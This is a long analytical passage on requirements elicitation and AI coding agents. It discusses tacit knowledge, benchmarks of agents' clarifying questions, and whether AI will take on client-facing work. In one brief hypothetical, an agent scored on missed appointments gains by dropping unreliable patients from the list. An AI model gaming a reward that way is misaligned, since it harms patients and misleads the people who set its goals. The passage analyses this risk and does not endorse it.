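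Christel and Kang (1992), in *Issues in Requirements Elicitation*, repeat a list of ten common problems in finding out what clients need. They classify seven as problems of understanding and only one as a problem of requirements changing over time. Users, for example, don't fully understand their own needs, and they make requests that can't be tested, such as for "user friendly" software. They also leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A clinic's receptionist would not think to mention that the doctors never see patients on Wednesday afternoons, because everyone she works with knows it.

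Leaving things out is usually sensible. Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues, who wrote about tacit knowledge in requirements work in 2013, observed that it lets people who share a background communicate briefly. Confusion starts when people do not share a background and fail to notice. Gervasi's group therefore asked separately whether the owner of each piece of knowledge could express it, whether anyone had done so, whether it was accessible, and whether it was relevant. The receptionist's Wednesday rule is relevant and easy to express, but the programmer does not know to ask about it.

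Two people can also use the same words without realising that they mean different things. Easterbrook retells the story of a city manager who promised better rubbish collection. Months later, citizens complained that nothing had improved. They had expected more frequent collections, while the manager had meant earlier, quieter and cheaper ones. One question would have exposed the difference, but nobody asked it because both sides thought they agreed.

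In a comment on Johnson's wiki page, Martine Devos writes that users may not want to describe the informal workarounds they use alongside the official procedure. For example, the clinic's receptionist may book two patients into one slot because she expects one not to come. If the manager has forbidden this, she is unlikely to mention it in a meeting about the new program.

The British sociologist Harry Collins calls knowledge of this kind relational. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. Relational knowledge stays unspoken because of the relations between people, who keep secrets or misjudge what others know. Nothing about the knowledge itself prevents anyone from stating it.

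Shaw calls context implicit if someone could, in principle, infer it from other information. She mentions Unblocked, a tool that tries to reconstruct a project's background from notes and conversations, and which needs access to all the internal discussions. An agent with the clinic's past calendar could similarly infer the Wednesday rule, since no appointment ever falls on a Wednesday afternoon. It might also notice the double bookings, but it would not know whether they were mistakes.

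### What people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick out a familiar face among thousands, but usually cannot explain how we recognise it.

Polanyi qualified his claim by describing a police method in which witnesses chose from a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses could then pass on much of what they knew about a face, though they still could not explain how they matched the pictures to their memory. A software prototype relies on the same ability, since a manager who cannot describe a good reminder can still point to one that sounds right.

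Collins divides the knowledge that people cannot simply tell one another into two kinds, somatic and collective. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's ability to balance. Scientists can write down the mechanics of a bicycle, but a learner cannot stay upright by following that description. Because the mechanics can be described, Collins sees no reason in principle why a machine could not balance a bicycle.

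Shaw saw how such knowledge can upset a software project when she visited a chemical plant. The company had just built a central control room where staff could monitor data from the whole site. The room gave them less control than they had expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a new smell, a change in a sound, or a whiff of oil as they walked around. The designers had put everything the instruments measured on the screens, but the instruments did not detect these smells and sounds.

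Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living there. Collins's example is cycling in traffic. A cyclist has to judge from a glance whether a driver will give way, and the conventions differ between cities. The clinic's program depends on similar judgements, such as how soon after a missed visit the clinic may ring a patient's daughter, or whether a second reminder will seem to an elderly patient like help or a reproach. The receptionist knows the answers for her town, but a rulebook would never cover all the cases, and the conventions change.

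Collins thought that this kind was the real barrier to machines, since nobody knew how to build one that takes part in social life. He wrote that more than a decade before language models could word a tactful reminder. These models have learned a great deal of social convention from text without anyone explaining it to them. Collins can still reply that copying a society's written record is different from keeping up with its habits as a member does, and that reply is strongest where the habits are local or recent.

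### What nobody has decided

A client can also be unable to answer a question because nobody has decided the answer yet. Suppose a program predicts which patients will miss their appointments. One doctor wants to double-book those slots to avoid wasting time. Another objects that the patients most likely to miss visits are often the sickest, and that they would wait longest on days when everyone comes. The manager has not thought about it. The clinic has no policy yet, so neither an interview nor months of observation can reveal one.

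In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems of this kind "wicked", with social problems such as poverty and crime in mind. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because each way of stating it points to a kind of solution. It has no natural stopping point, and its solutions are better or worse, not true or false. Citing their paper, Shaw adds that planners have to reconcile different views of the problem, and that some of those concerned will not voice opinions that go against social norms.

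She illustrates the point with an example from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think. Eight experts from different disciplines offered eight solutions to malnutrition in Cali, Colombia. Nutritionists looked for the best diet that people could buy at current prices. Agronomists wanted to grow more protein, but children with intestinal parasites stayed malnourished. Public health specialists therefore worked on water and sanitation, economists on incomes, and others on who owned the fertile land. They all agreed that malnutrition was urgent, but each defined the problem differently.

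Missed appointments look a little like this. A programmer sees forgetful patients, a transport planner sees a lack of buses, and a doctor may see people who are afraid of a diagnosis. Each view leads to a different requirement. But the clinic's problem is much tamer than hunger in Cali. The manager has the authority to choose, and she can count missed visits to see whether her choice helped. Rittel and Webber also stressed that planners cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. The clinic, by contrast, can try a reminder policy for a month and drop it, although patients who stopped keeping a calendar in that time may not start again.

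Most software lies somewhere between these examples. Writing a sorting routine is not a wicked problem, and neither is porting a program from one language to another. The term fits best where many groups have a stake in the result and no one person can settle their differences.

Writing a specification can hide such differences. Easterbrook argues that most development methods demand one consistent specification, so teams suppress conflicts when they write it, often by adopting one group's view and losing the others. If the clinic's specification contains only the first doctor's policy, the conflict returns when the second doctor sees the program running and requests a change, which counts as volatility. Christel and Kang quote a source that describes writing a requirements specification as iterative and "not, in general, self-terminating". People therefore have to decide when the document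 is good enough.

An AI could help with undecided questions by setting out the options and estimating how each would affect waiting times. It might also predict which policy the clinic would choose. But if it predicts that the manager will side with the first doctor, she still has to make the decision, and the second doctor would be right to complain if the program treated the prediction as her decision.

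### Shaw's digital shadows

Shaw lists unspoken knowledge as one of three inherent limits on AI in software development. She compares the digital shadows in a language model's training data to the shadows in a well-known puzzle, in which an object casts a square shadow from the front, a triangular one from the side and a round one from above. A solid block and a folded paper cup can both cast all three. The shadows do not show which object cast them, or that the cup is disposable, or that it has to hold water.

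According to Shaw, the same thing happens inside software companies. In several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference, researchers used AI to reconstruct the design of existing programs from their code. The tools mostly recovered the parts and their dependencies, but mostly failed to recover the ideas that led to that structure. Shaw cites other writers who describe software development as an oral tradition, in which the reasons for decisions pass from person to person and are lost when people leave. She also reports that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is now trying to hire back senior engineers.

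The conference papers are her most direct evidence. They show what those tools could not recover from code alone, but a project's e-mails and meeting notes might have supplied some of the missing reasons. The Ford example shows that experienced engineers knew things the company needed, but not whether anyone had tried to record that knowledge first.

Shaw is surely right that a model cannot learn from its training data what the data do not reflect. But knowledge that nobody has put into words can still show up in data. Nobody can list the rules for recognising a face, yet programs learned to do it from labelled photographs. If the chemical company put microphones and gas sensors around its plant and kept the readings with a log of faults, a program might learn which readings come before a fault, without any operator having to explain anything. Somebody would still have to guess which signals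 were worth recording, but the operators could at least point out where they stopped to listen.

Some of what Shaw calls tacit is easy to say. While travelling in Finland, she spent a day and a half looking for alcohol fuel for her camping stove before she learned that only petrol stations with staff sold it. She gives this as an example of the tacit knowledge needed to get around in another culture. A Finnish camper could have told her this in a sentence, and since she has published the story, a model can learn it too. Shaw herself jokes that her associations with a sunflower scarf, a souvenir from Amsterdam, were tacit until she posted the document online.

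An AI system may therefore get what its training data lack from other sources. The clinic's calendar would show the Wednesday rule. An interview, by a person or an AI, could reveal the shared phones. Recordings of the receptionist's calls might show how she decides whom to ring twice, even if she cannot explain it. But these sources also have gaps. Records omit what nobody thought to enter, people in interviews protect themselves, and a receptionist who knows she is being recorded may stop double-booking until the recording ends.

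A patient's new phone number is missing simply because it is private and recent, not because it is tacit, so a larger model trained on more text would also lack it.

All these sources also bring in information from outside the code. A person could collect it and hand it to a confined agent as a file, but would still have to decide what to collect. One file is enough for the Wednesday rule, but capturing the receptionist's feel for her patients would take months of recordings, made with the patients' consent, and the recordings would still not show whose appointment the clinic should double-book.

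## How well do AI systems find out what people want built?

An AI system that asked good questions could do some of the elicitation that the confinement argument leaves to people. The clinic's receptionist, for example, would explain the Wednesday rule to anyone who raised the subject. Researchers tested whether AI systems can do this kind of questioning in 2025 and 2026, mostly by giving coding agents incomplete requests or by having language models interview clients, nearly all of whom were played by students or other language models.

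### Do coding agents notice what is missing?

In July 2025 Alex Gu, a graduate student quoted by MIT, called it critical for AI to know when to ask the user for clarification. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Ambig-SWE* that models of that time rarely did so unprompted. They started with 500 real reports of problems in Python programs, all of which human reviewers had judged detailed enough to act on. OpenAI's GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by cutting code snippets and error messages. The agents worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one plus a user they could question. GPT-4o played the user and had access to the full report.

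All six models, from 2024 and 2025, fixed more problems when they could ask questions, up to 74 per cent more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its score with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. But the instructions in this experiment required the models to ask. Without those instructions, the models mostly guessed and went ahead. Even when encouraged to ask where necessary, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reliably told incomplete reports from complete ones, with 89 and 84 per cent accuracy.

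Some of the questions were unnecessary. In 31 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-v2 got the user to tell it which files to change, though it could have found them in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12 per cent. The deleted details were also largely technical, and a good programmer can sometimes recover an error message by reproducing the error. *Ambig-SWE* therefore covers missing technical information better than missing knowledge of what users need.

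### A client with a hidden brief

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the clinic's situation. It uses 100 jobs from Upwork, a website where firms hire freelancers. In each job, a client had paid at least $4,000 for new software. Several of the researchers work for Upwork.

To prepare a task, GPT-6 Astra read the client's original request and later messages to the freelancer, and listed the requirements that mattered, including some the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the results for consistency. The agent under test received an incomplete request and a workspace with some files and invented data. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client. It had the complete list and answered the agent's questions without volunteering the rest. Another copy of Luna checked each reply before the agent saw it. The agent could ask any number of questions and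 decided when to stop.

The researchers continued from the end of the conversation in two separate runs. In one, the agent wrote the software without further contact and passed only if the program met every acceptance test. In the other, it answered about five questions on what the client wanted, and Luna graded the answers as correct, partly correct or wrong. The runs were separate because a question can reveal a requirement to the agent writing the software. If the clinic's program were one of the tasks, the hidden list might require a single text for a patient with three appointments in one morning. The program from the first run would have to follow that rule, and the agent in the second run would have to explain it.

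All nine models were released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks, 67 of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60. GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39. To find out how much the conversation contributed, Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models without a client, and again with all the requirements in writing.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: single requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: single requirements met |
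|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request and files | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| The same, plus a conversation with the client | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| All requirements in writing | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

The first row is close to a strictly confined agent that has only what the client wrote down at the start. Using the files and its general knowledge, it recovered more than a third of the requirements, but almost never all the requirements for a single task. In the last row, the agent is confined but the client has written everything down, and even a cheap model passed most tasks. Luna failed 51 tasks with a conversation and 25 with the complete document, so missing information seems to account for about half of its failures.

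The agents stopped asking too early. When they ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed on average only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model and excluding conversations of unusual length. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem, as the agents got 3 to 6 per cent of fully explained requirements wrong. Better questions, or more of them, could presumably raise the scores a good deal without any improvement in programming.

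Li and colleagues made the clients easier to satisfy than the original ones. They kept only the final version of any requirement a client had changed during the job, left out design work that was hard to grade, and replaced the clients' accounts and live systems with local substitutes. In the original conversations where new requirements came up, an average of 69 per cent of them appeared in the first quarter of the recorded time. A freelancer who asked questions only at the start might have missed the rest, especially if the client had not yet thought of them.

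### Requirements that arrive during the work

The two cheaper models did much worse when Li and colleagues let them keep talking to the client while writing code. Luna passed 26 tasks instead of 49, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13 instead of 39. Continued conversation should help an agent catch late requirements, but the researchers suspect that the agents mixed up current requirements with assumptions that later answers had overturned.

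In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in stronger models. They converted 75 tasks from existing tests of coding agents into conversations. A simulated user starts with a vague request, looks through the agent's files after each round of work, criticises what it finds and adds requirements one at a time. They modelled this user on a type common in recordings of real sessions, an expert who writes short messages and nitpicks. Given all the requirements at the start, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48 per cent. In conversation, they solved 27 and 25 per cent.

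The user's pickiness explains only a little of the fall. GPT-5.5 solved 29 per cent when a plainer simulated user gave requirements when asked. Bugs in the code and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the causes the researchers identified in failed attempts. Another 12 per cent came from the simulated user never mentioning something the agent needed, a flaw in the test that makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were.

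An agent that forgets an instruction given an hour earlier has failed to keep track of the work, and a better memory or a running list of requirements might help without any further contact with users. These results are therefore only weak evidence for leaving changing requirements to people. They suggest that the agents of mid-2026 worked better from a finished document than with a client who kept adding requirements.

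### Interviews by language models

The sole purpose of a requirements interview is to find out what the client wants, whereas a coding agent usually asks questions to get on with a task. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o interview students who played the owner of either a hair salon or a group of ski resorts. The students first read a description of their business, from which the researchers had drawn up eight requirements for the salon and twelve for the resorts. Over 33 interviews, GPT-4o did best with instructions of only three sentences, obtaining 61 per cent of the requirements in full and another 13 per cent in part. Longer instructions based on published interviewing guidelines produced a better closing summary but fewer requirements.

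Korn and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people only on interviewing mistakes, such as asking overlong questions or leaving out necessary ones. It made about as many mistakes as their human interviewers, who were students with some training. It is hard to say whether 61 per cent is good without knowing how many requirements a human interviewer would have obtained.

Newer models scored lower in a stricter test. For *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote vague requests for 101 websites and hid 632 details about how each site should work, what it should contain and how it should look. The model being tested could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and a client simulated by a GPT-5 model revealed a detail only in answer to a relevant question. DeepSeek V3.2 did best of seven models from the second half of 2025 and early 2026, obtaining 32 per cent of the details. GPT-5.2 obtained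 13 per cent although it used nearly all its questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 obtained 8 per cent and usually stopped after about six questions. The salon's eight requirements were much broader than these details, so the lower scores do not mean that the newer models were worse interviewers than GPT-4o.

None of the seven models found more than about 1 per cent of the details about a site's appearance. They found many more of the other details, so they probably missed these because they hardly asked about appearance, which a checklist could correct. In *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group built an interviewer that works through a list of topics and reorders it as the client answers. On the same 101 websites, it increased the share of details found by up to 33 per cent over earlier methods. But the list's main headings include interaction, content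 and style, which are also the categories of the hidden details. Some of the gain may therefore come from how well the list happens to match this test's answers, and it might suit a clinic's needs less well.

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which the company's model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each, using a plan that human researchers had reviewed. The professionals discussed their own use of AI at work and how they felt about it, so the test did not measure how well Claude finds out requirements. It does show that an AI system can question more people in a short time than most software teams could, which would help a hospital network more than a small clinic.

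The answers also show two limits of interviews in general. In the interviews, 65 per cent of people said AI mainly helped them with their work rather than doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, the helping share was 47 per cent. The groups may have differed, but people may also describe their own work inaccurately, in which case even a perfect interviewer would record the wrong thing. A microbiologist mentioned a bacterial strain that needed various steps when the cells reached particular colours, which "have to be seen to be understood". Claude could learn from this answer that such knowledge existed, but not how to recognise the colours.

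*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a report on using an AI interviewer in two research studies, recommends such systems as a complement to human interviewers, for short, focused interviews where little is at stake. That would not cover a conversation about whether the receptionist secretly double-books appointments. The paper also warns of shallow follow-up questions and summaries that omit relevant details.

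### What a written answer key cannot test

To score an interview automatically, researchers need to know the right answers in advance. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, simulates the user with a table that pairs expected questions with prepared replies. If the agent asks in which order to sort a list, the reply is to sort it in descending order. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) also settles the answers before the conversation begins. It uses a language model to turn the title of a problem report into a request and remove any details that would let an agent proceed without asking.

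Jin and colleagues told the simulated client in *ReqElicitGym* that whenever a question fell outside its list, it should politely say it did not care. A person often responds differently. Suppose an interviewer asks the clinic's manager whether a reminder may mention which doctor the patient is seeing. She has never considered this, but she thinks of the clinic's psychiatrist, whose patients may share a phone with their family, and decides that no text should name a doctor. The question helped her form the requirement. If that item were not on the simulated client's list, the client would have said it did not mind, and the test would have counted a useful question as wasted.

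Such tests therefore measure how well an AI system finds out what a client already knows and is willing to say. They cannot measure how well it helps a client decide, and they largely leave out what clients know but cannot put into words.

An interview from Korn and colleagues' study comes closer to a case where nobody has yet worked out what is needed. GPT-4o asked how a customer would make a booking, and the student playing the salon owner answered, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?" The model then proposed a sequence of pages. With the short instructions, 15 per cent of its questions introduced ideas the client had not raised, such as loyalty programmes, and the researchers noticed that these suggestions sometimes changed the direction of the conversation. Human consultants also make such suggestions. But a client who accepts one may have discovered a need or may just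 be agreeing with a confident interviewer, and the list of requirements doesn't show which. Because the salon was fictional, nobody could check later whether the suggested pages suited it.

It is also uncertain how closely simulated clients resemble people. Jin and colleagues compared theirs with the clients in 33 interviews and found substantial agreement on when to reveal a requirement. The clients in those interviews, whom they call real users, were very probably the students playing a part, because the interviews concerned the same salon and ski resorts that Korn and colleagues had used, with the same number for each. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) cites other studies in which simulated users differed from real ones in how they interacted and where they failed. It bases its simulated users instead on recordings of people working with coding agents, and has them respond to whatever a new agent does.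 That makes the conversations more natural, but some of the recorded wishes may have been reactions to what the first agent built, and the same person could have wanted something else after seeing a different program.

### Two research projects without a client

Deciding what to build can be hard even without a client. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing, and access to the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for such a conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the result.

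The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found unsupported conclusions. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after trials on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

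The agents could get criticism throughout by sending drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents needed to change the research in response, but they mostly added caveats to their findings. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running coding agents, and saw nearly all the same failures.

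These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The task had no client whose wishes the agent could misread, so the results are evidence about judgement in research but provide little evidence about elicitation. They still matter for the confinement argument, because the agents had the web, the tools and a clearly stated question, and did not recognise when their work was inadequate. At least part of the difficulty of deciding what is worth doing therefore came from something other than a lack of access to the world. If models improve at this kind of judgement, they could take over more essential work without leaving the sandbox.

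### Prototypes in an afternoon

So far the AI has had to find out what people want by asking, but it can also build something and let them react to it, as Brooks advised in 1986. A prototype used to take a programmer days or weeks, so a client might see one or two. In *SWE-Clar*, asking the questions and writing the program cost an average of $5.39 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna, not counting the models that played the client and checked the client's replies. The tasks leave out some of the work the original clients paid thousands of dollars for, such as connecting the software to live accounts. But at these prices the clinic's manager could compare a dozen versions.

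Automating the accidental part would then also make the essential part easier. The speed-up formula gave a limit of two times for the clinic's ten-day job because it held the five days with the manager fixed. If seeing working versions helps her decide in three days, and the agent writes the code in half a day, the job takes three and a half days, which is almost three times as fast as before. At the company that doubled its pull requests, faster coding instead created more work for reviewers. Either effect could be larger in a given project.

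There is little direct evidence that cheap prototypes help clients. Recordings of real coding sessions, on which Raghavendra and colleagues based their simulated user, suggest that developers often begin with a vague instruction and correct or change it once they see what the agent has made. But developers can read code and know what software can do, so a receptionist may not work the same way.

The experiments with continuing feedback mainly measured its drawbacks. In both *SWE-INTERACT* and *SWE-Clar*, agents did worse when requirements reached them during the work. But the simulated users had a complete list of requirements from the beginning, so they could not discover what they wanted by seeing a version. The user in *SWE-INTERACT* could only search and read the agent's files and never ran the program. A fair test of prototyping would need people with a real problem, some of whom try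 working versions while others only answer questions, and would check some months later which group got more useful software.

Shaw cautions that a prototype is not a product, and *SWE-Clar* suggests how easily a client could confuse the two. GPT-6 Astra's programs met 88.5 per cent of the individual requirements, but a third of the programs failed at least one acceptance test. Luna's programs met 83 per cent, and half failed at least one test. A program that does five things out of six correctly may look finished in a short demonstration, particularly if the sixth involves an unusual case that nobody thinks to try.

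A demonstration also reveals only what the people watching know or notice. When the clinic's manager tries the reminder program with invented patients, she may notice the triple texts but not the out-of-date numbers, because the invented patients all have working phones. Trying ten more versions made the same afternoon would not help her find them either. To learn about the numbers or the morning bus, the clinic has to text real patients and wait to see who comes.

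## Does automating the code leave the rest to people or draw AI into it?

Once the reminders go out to real patients, somebody has to see who came, find out why the others did not, and decide what to change. The fourth step of the confinement argument allows for people to keep this work and leave the AI with the code, or for the AI to take it on as well. Writers who expect people to keep it mostly focus on who should make the decisions. Those who expect the AI to take it on look at costs and incentives, which can move the work to an AI regardless of who is supposed to be in charge.

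### The case that people keep it

*The Specification Paradox* claims that the better AI systems become at generating software, the more their users depend on good specifications written by people. When programmers wrote the code, the code was the reliable record of what a program did, so an out-of-date document did limited harm. If an AI generates the code from the document, any mistake in the document goes straight into the program. The manager's sentence about texting patients 24 hours before a visit used to go to a programmer, who could ring her with questions. If it goes to a coding agent instead, its wording determines more directly what the program does.

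*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* reaches a similar view from published research and from talks, interviews and posts by well-known AI researchers and engineers. It predicts that engineers will write fewer first drafts of code and spend more time stating what they want, supervising agents, checking the results and taking responsibility for them. It describes the future as "bounded autonomy inside engineered control loops". The people studied were chosen for their range of opinion and are not a representative sample, so the paper records what influential people expect and does not measure how the work has shifted.

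Neither paper shows that a person has to write the specification. If good specifications become more valuable, an AI that can write them also becomes more valuable. The agents in *SWE-Clar* worked out many unstated requirements, especially when they could question the client. *The Specification Paradox* therefore goes too far for the models of late 2026 when it says that language models do not negotiate requirements or infer an organisation's unstated aims by themselves.

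People may also stay involved because agents cannot yet maintain a program for long. *Agentic Software* cites EvoClaw, which tested 12 leading models on series of changes, each building on the last, so that errors accumulate. Scores fell from over 80 per cent on isolated tasks to at most 38 per cent on these series. But keeping a program sound through many changes is mostly a design difficulty, and better memory and checking should narrow the gap, according to the paper.

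### Being able to decide and being entitled to decide

A firmer reason to expect people to keep part of the work is that some decisions are theirs to make, regardless of what models can do. The manager runs the clinic, so it is up to her to decide what its reminders should achieve. An AI might know more about missed appointments than she does and might predict her choice correctly, but that would not entitle it to decide for her, just as a well-informed patient is not entitled to set the clinic's opening hours.

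This entitlement covers less of the work than it may seem to. The manager has authority over the requirement because it expresses what she wants. Whether a phone number still works is a question of fact that nobody can settle by authority, so whoever can best find out may as well do it. She also cannot make decisions that belong to other people, such as consenting to texts on a patient's behalf.

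| Question at the clinic | Who is entitled to settle it | What an AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Should the clinic double-book patients who often miss visits? | The manager | Set out the options and predict her choice |
| May the clinic text this patient? | The patient | Ask, and record the answer |
| Does the number on file still work? | Nobody, because it is a question of fact | Find out, if it has a telephone line |
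| How should the program store appointments? | Whoever the manager puts in charge of building it | Decide, if that person lets it |

However capable AI becomes, the manager and the patient keep the right to decide the first two questions, but they can delegate those decisions. The manager may tell the agent to double-book whenever it expects this to save time, as she might tell a receptionist she trusts. She is still responsible for the results and can withdraw the permission, but until she does, the agent decides which patients wait.

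Companies sometimes mix authority with ability when they describe what people still do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that its staff still choose what to work on, assess which ideas and findings deserve more effort, and have the final word on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Deciding on deployment is a matter of authority, but judging which ideas are promising is largely an ability. An AI could become better at it than the people who do it now, and nobody would lose any authority as a result.

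Exercising authority also takes time. The Decoder summarises a scenario from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. At the lower figure, each person would direct the work of 100 and have less than five minutes in an eight-hour day to consider each one's daily output. At the higher figure, they would have about 29 seconds. The 100 people would have time to examine very little of the work closely, even though they would still have authority over all of it.

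### When the slow part becomes the main cost

The other position starts from the work that remains after an agent has sped up the coding. On the clinic's ten-day job, if an agent writes the code ten times as fast, the five days with the manager become 91 per cent of the work instead of half. Doubling the agent's speed again would save only a quarter of a day, while halving the time with the manager would save two and a half days. A firm that builds such programs for many clinics therefore has good reason to try to shorten those conversations next, perhaps by having an AI interview each manager before a person gets involved.

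Something like this has already happened with code review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck inside Anthropic as its model Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The company whose engineers doubled their pull requests came to rely heavily on automated reviews. The slowest step attracted attention in both cases and automation in one. But reviewing code is largely technical work, so these cases don't show that automation has reached conversations with clients.

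*Agentic Software*, whose author works for an investment company, proposes that a person state the desired result and its limits, an agent do all the work to reach it, and the person then audit the outcome. The paper argues that as long as each change has to pass through requirements, design, code, tests and release, it cannot happen faster than the people involved can communicate. It also predicts that suppliers will charge for outcomes instead of selling licences or subscriptions.

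Payment for outcomes would change what a supplier wants its agent to do. A supplier that charges a clinic a monthly fee for a reminder program has done its job when the texts go out on time. If the clinic instead pays for each missed appointment the program prevents, the supplier earns nothing, even with perfect code, when patients still don't come. The supplier would then want the agent to correct phone numbers and reschedule visits, and would ask the clinic for a phone line and access to its calendar.

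The high cost of the human part creates pressure to automate it but doesn't make it possible to automate, and some of that time may be well spent. If the manager spends two of the five days getting her doctors to agree on double-booking, an AI that skips those days saves time by leaving the disagreement unresolved. A clinic could also respond to the pressure by using the money it saves on coding to give the receptionist more hours for ringing patients.

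### When better work needs more access

An agent may also need more than the specification to do its job well. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang gives the example of a simple command-line calculator. Somebody who asks for one expects a short script and would be baffled if the agent added automated tests, crash reporting and usage tracking. But if the owner plans to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request can be worded the same way in both cases, so a senior engineer decides what extra work to do by finding out what the program is for.

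ezyang compares this with an experienced engineer who joins a large company to lead a project lasting several years. The newcomer does not start coding straight away, but reads code and documents, talks to people, follows the colleagues who handle breakdowns and tries a few small tasks. An AI that did the same work would need much of the same access.

Each further source that the agent could read at the clinic would improve the program. Delivery reports from the phone company would show which texts never arrived. This would reveal disconnected numbers, but not numbers since reassigned to strangers, who receive the texts without any error. The staff's messages might mention a stranger who complained, and notes from meetings would show that the two doctors disagree about double-booking. The clinic might never have shown those messages and notes to an outside programmer.

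*The Specification Paradox* cites an experiment on a much smaller scale, in which language models interpreted requirements for complying with regulations. GPT-4 was right about 41 per cent of the time when given single sentences, and about 81 per cent when given the surrounding paragraph. GPT-4 is an old model, and a paragraph is far less text than a clinic's correspondence, but the size of the gain helps to explain why users keep giving their agents more to read.

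An AI can be given more to read without being given more power to act. The manager could copy the messages into a file and leave the agent in its sandbox. This stops working once the agent has to ask questions, because sending the receptionist a message is a small action outside the sandbox. It also fails when people can learn something only by using the program. As ezyang points out, nobody can get experience of releasing a feature until they have released it, however long that takes.

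Users may not let agents behave this way. ezyang expects people to be surprised if a coding agent starts asking about partner teams and the company's priorities for the next six months. He also predicts that the trend in progress on longer tasks will change when a task needs more background than the software around the model can supply as it works. If he is right, many agents will do less than they could because people leave them out of the meetings where that background is discussed.

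### When developers train for the whole job

Developers could also train models for the world-facing part directly. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so developers need an automatic way to score each attempt. Erdil and colleagues explain that this is easy when a thorough set of tests exists, but much harder when an agent has to follow open-ended instructions from a customer who has no full technical specification in mind. They compare the training environments of 2025 to learning software engineering without using the internet, searching the office messaging program, or ever working with more than two people at once. They want to build richer environments and expect models trained in them to eventually learn on the job from their own successes and failures.

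An environment of this kind for the clinic might contain a simulated manager with a vague request, patients who change their phone numbers, and a bus that stops running. A score based on tests would reward an agent for meeting the specification by sending texts on time, whereas a score based on missed visits over three simulated months would reward it for meeting the requirement. With the second score, the agent would gain by discovering outdated phone numbers, but also by removing unreliable patients from the list, unless the developer penalised that. It is unclear whether such training would teach a model to steer outcomes more generally, but it would certainly teach the model to work beyond the code.

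Researchers have since worked around part of the scoring problem. *SWE-Clar* and *SWE-INTERACT* automatically score agents on jobs in which a simulated client holds back or adds requirements. They are tests, but a developer could build training tasks the same way. Such tasks would still not teach an agent to help a client decide, because they depend on a written answer key.

Mechanize builds training environments, so it gains if readers believe both that something is missing and that better training will supply it. Even so, Erdil and colleagues do not predict a quick end to the profession. They note that compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, already produce nearly all machine code, yet employment of software engineers still grew over the past 25 years. They expect software engineering to be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate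 and among the last it finishes, which would leave the work outside the code to people for years before AI takes it over. Parts of the job suit AI very well, but the whole job includes nearly everything a person can do at a computer, so AI may take over a large share of other office work first.

### What AI companies report about their own work

Two AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research and engineering their models do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of this work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most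 of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above.

None of the work had reached AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem, decide what to do about it and deploy the solution. People would therefore give up the essential part in moving from AL4 to AL5. Even at AL4, though, the AI has to work out a good deal for itself when given a high-level prompt.

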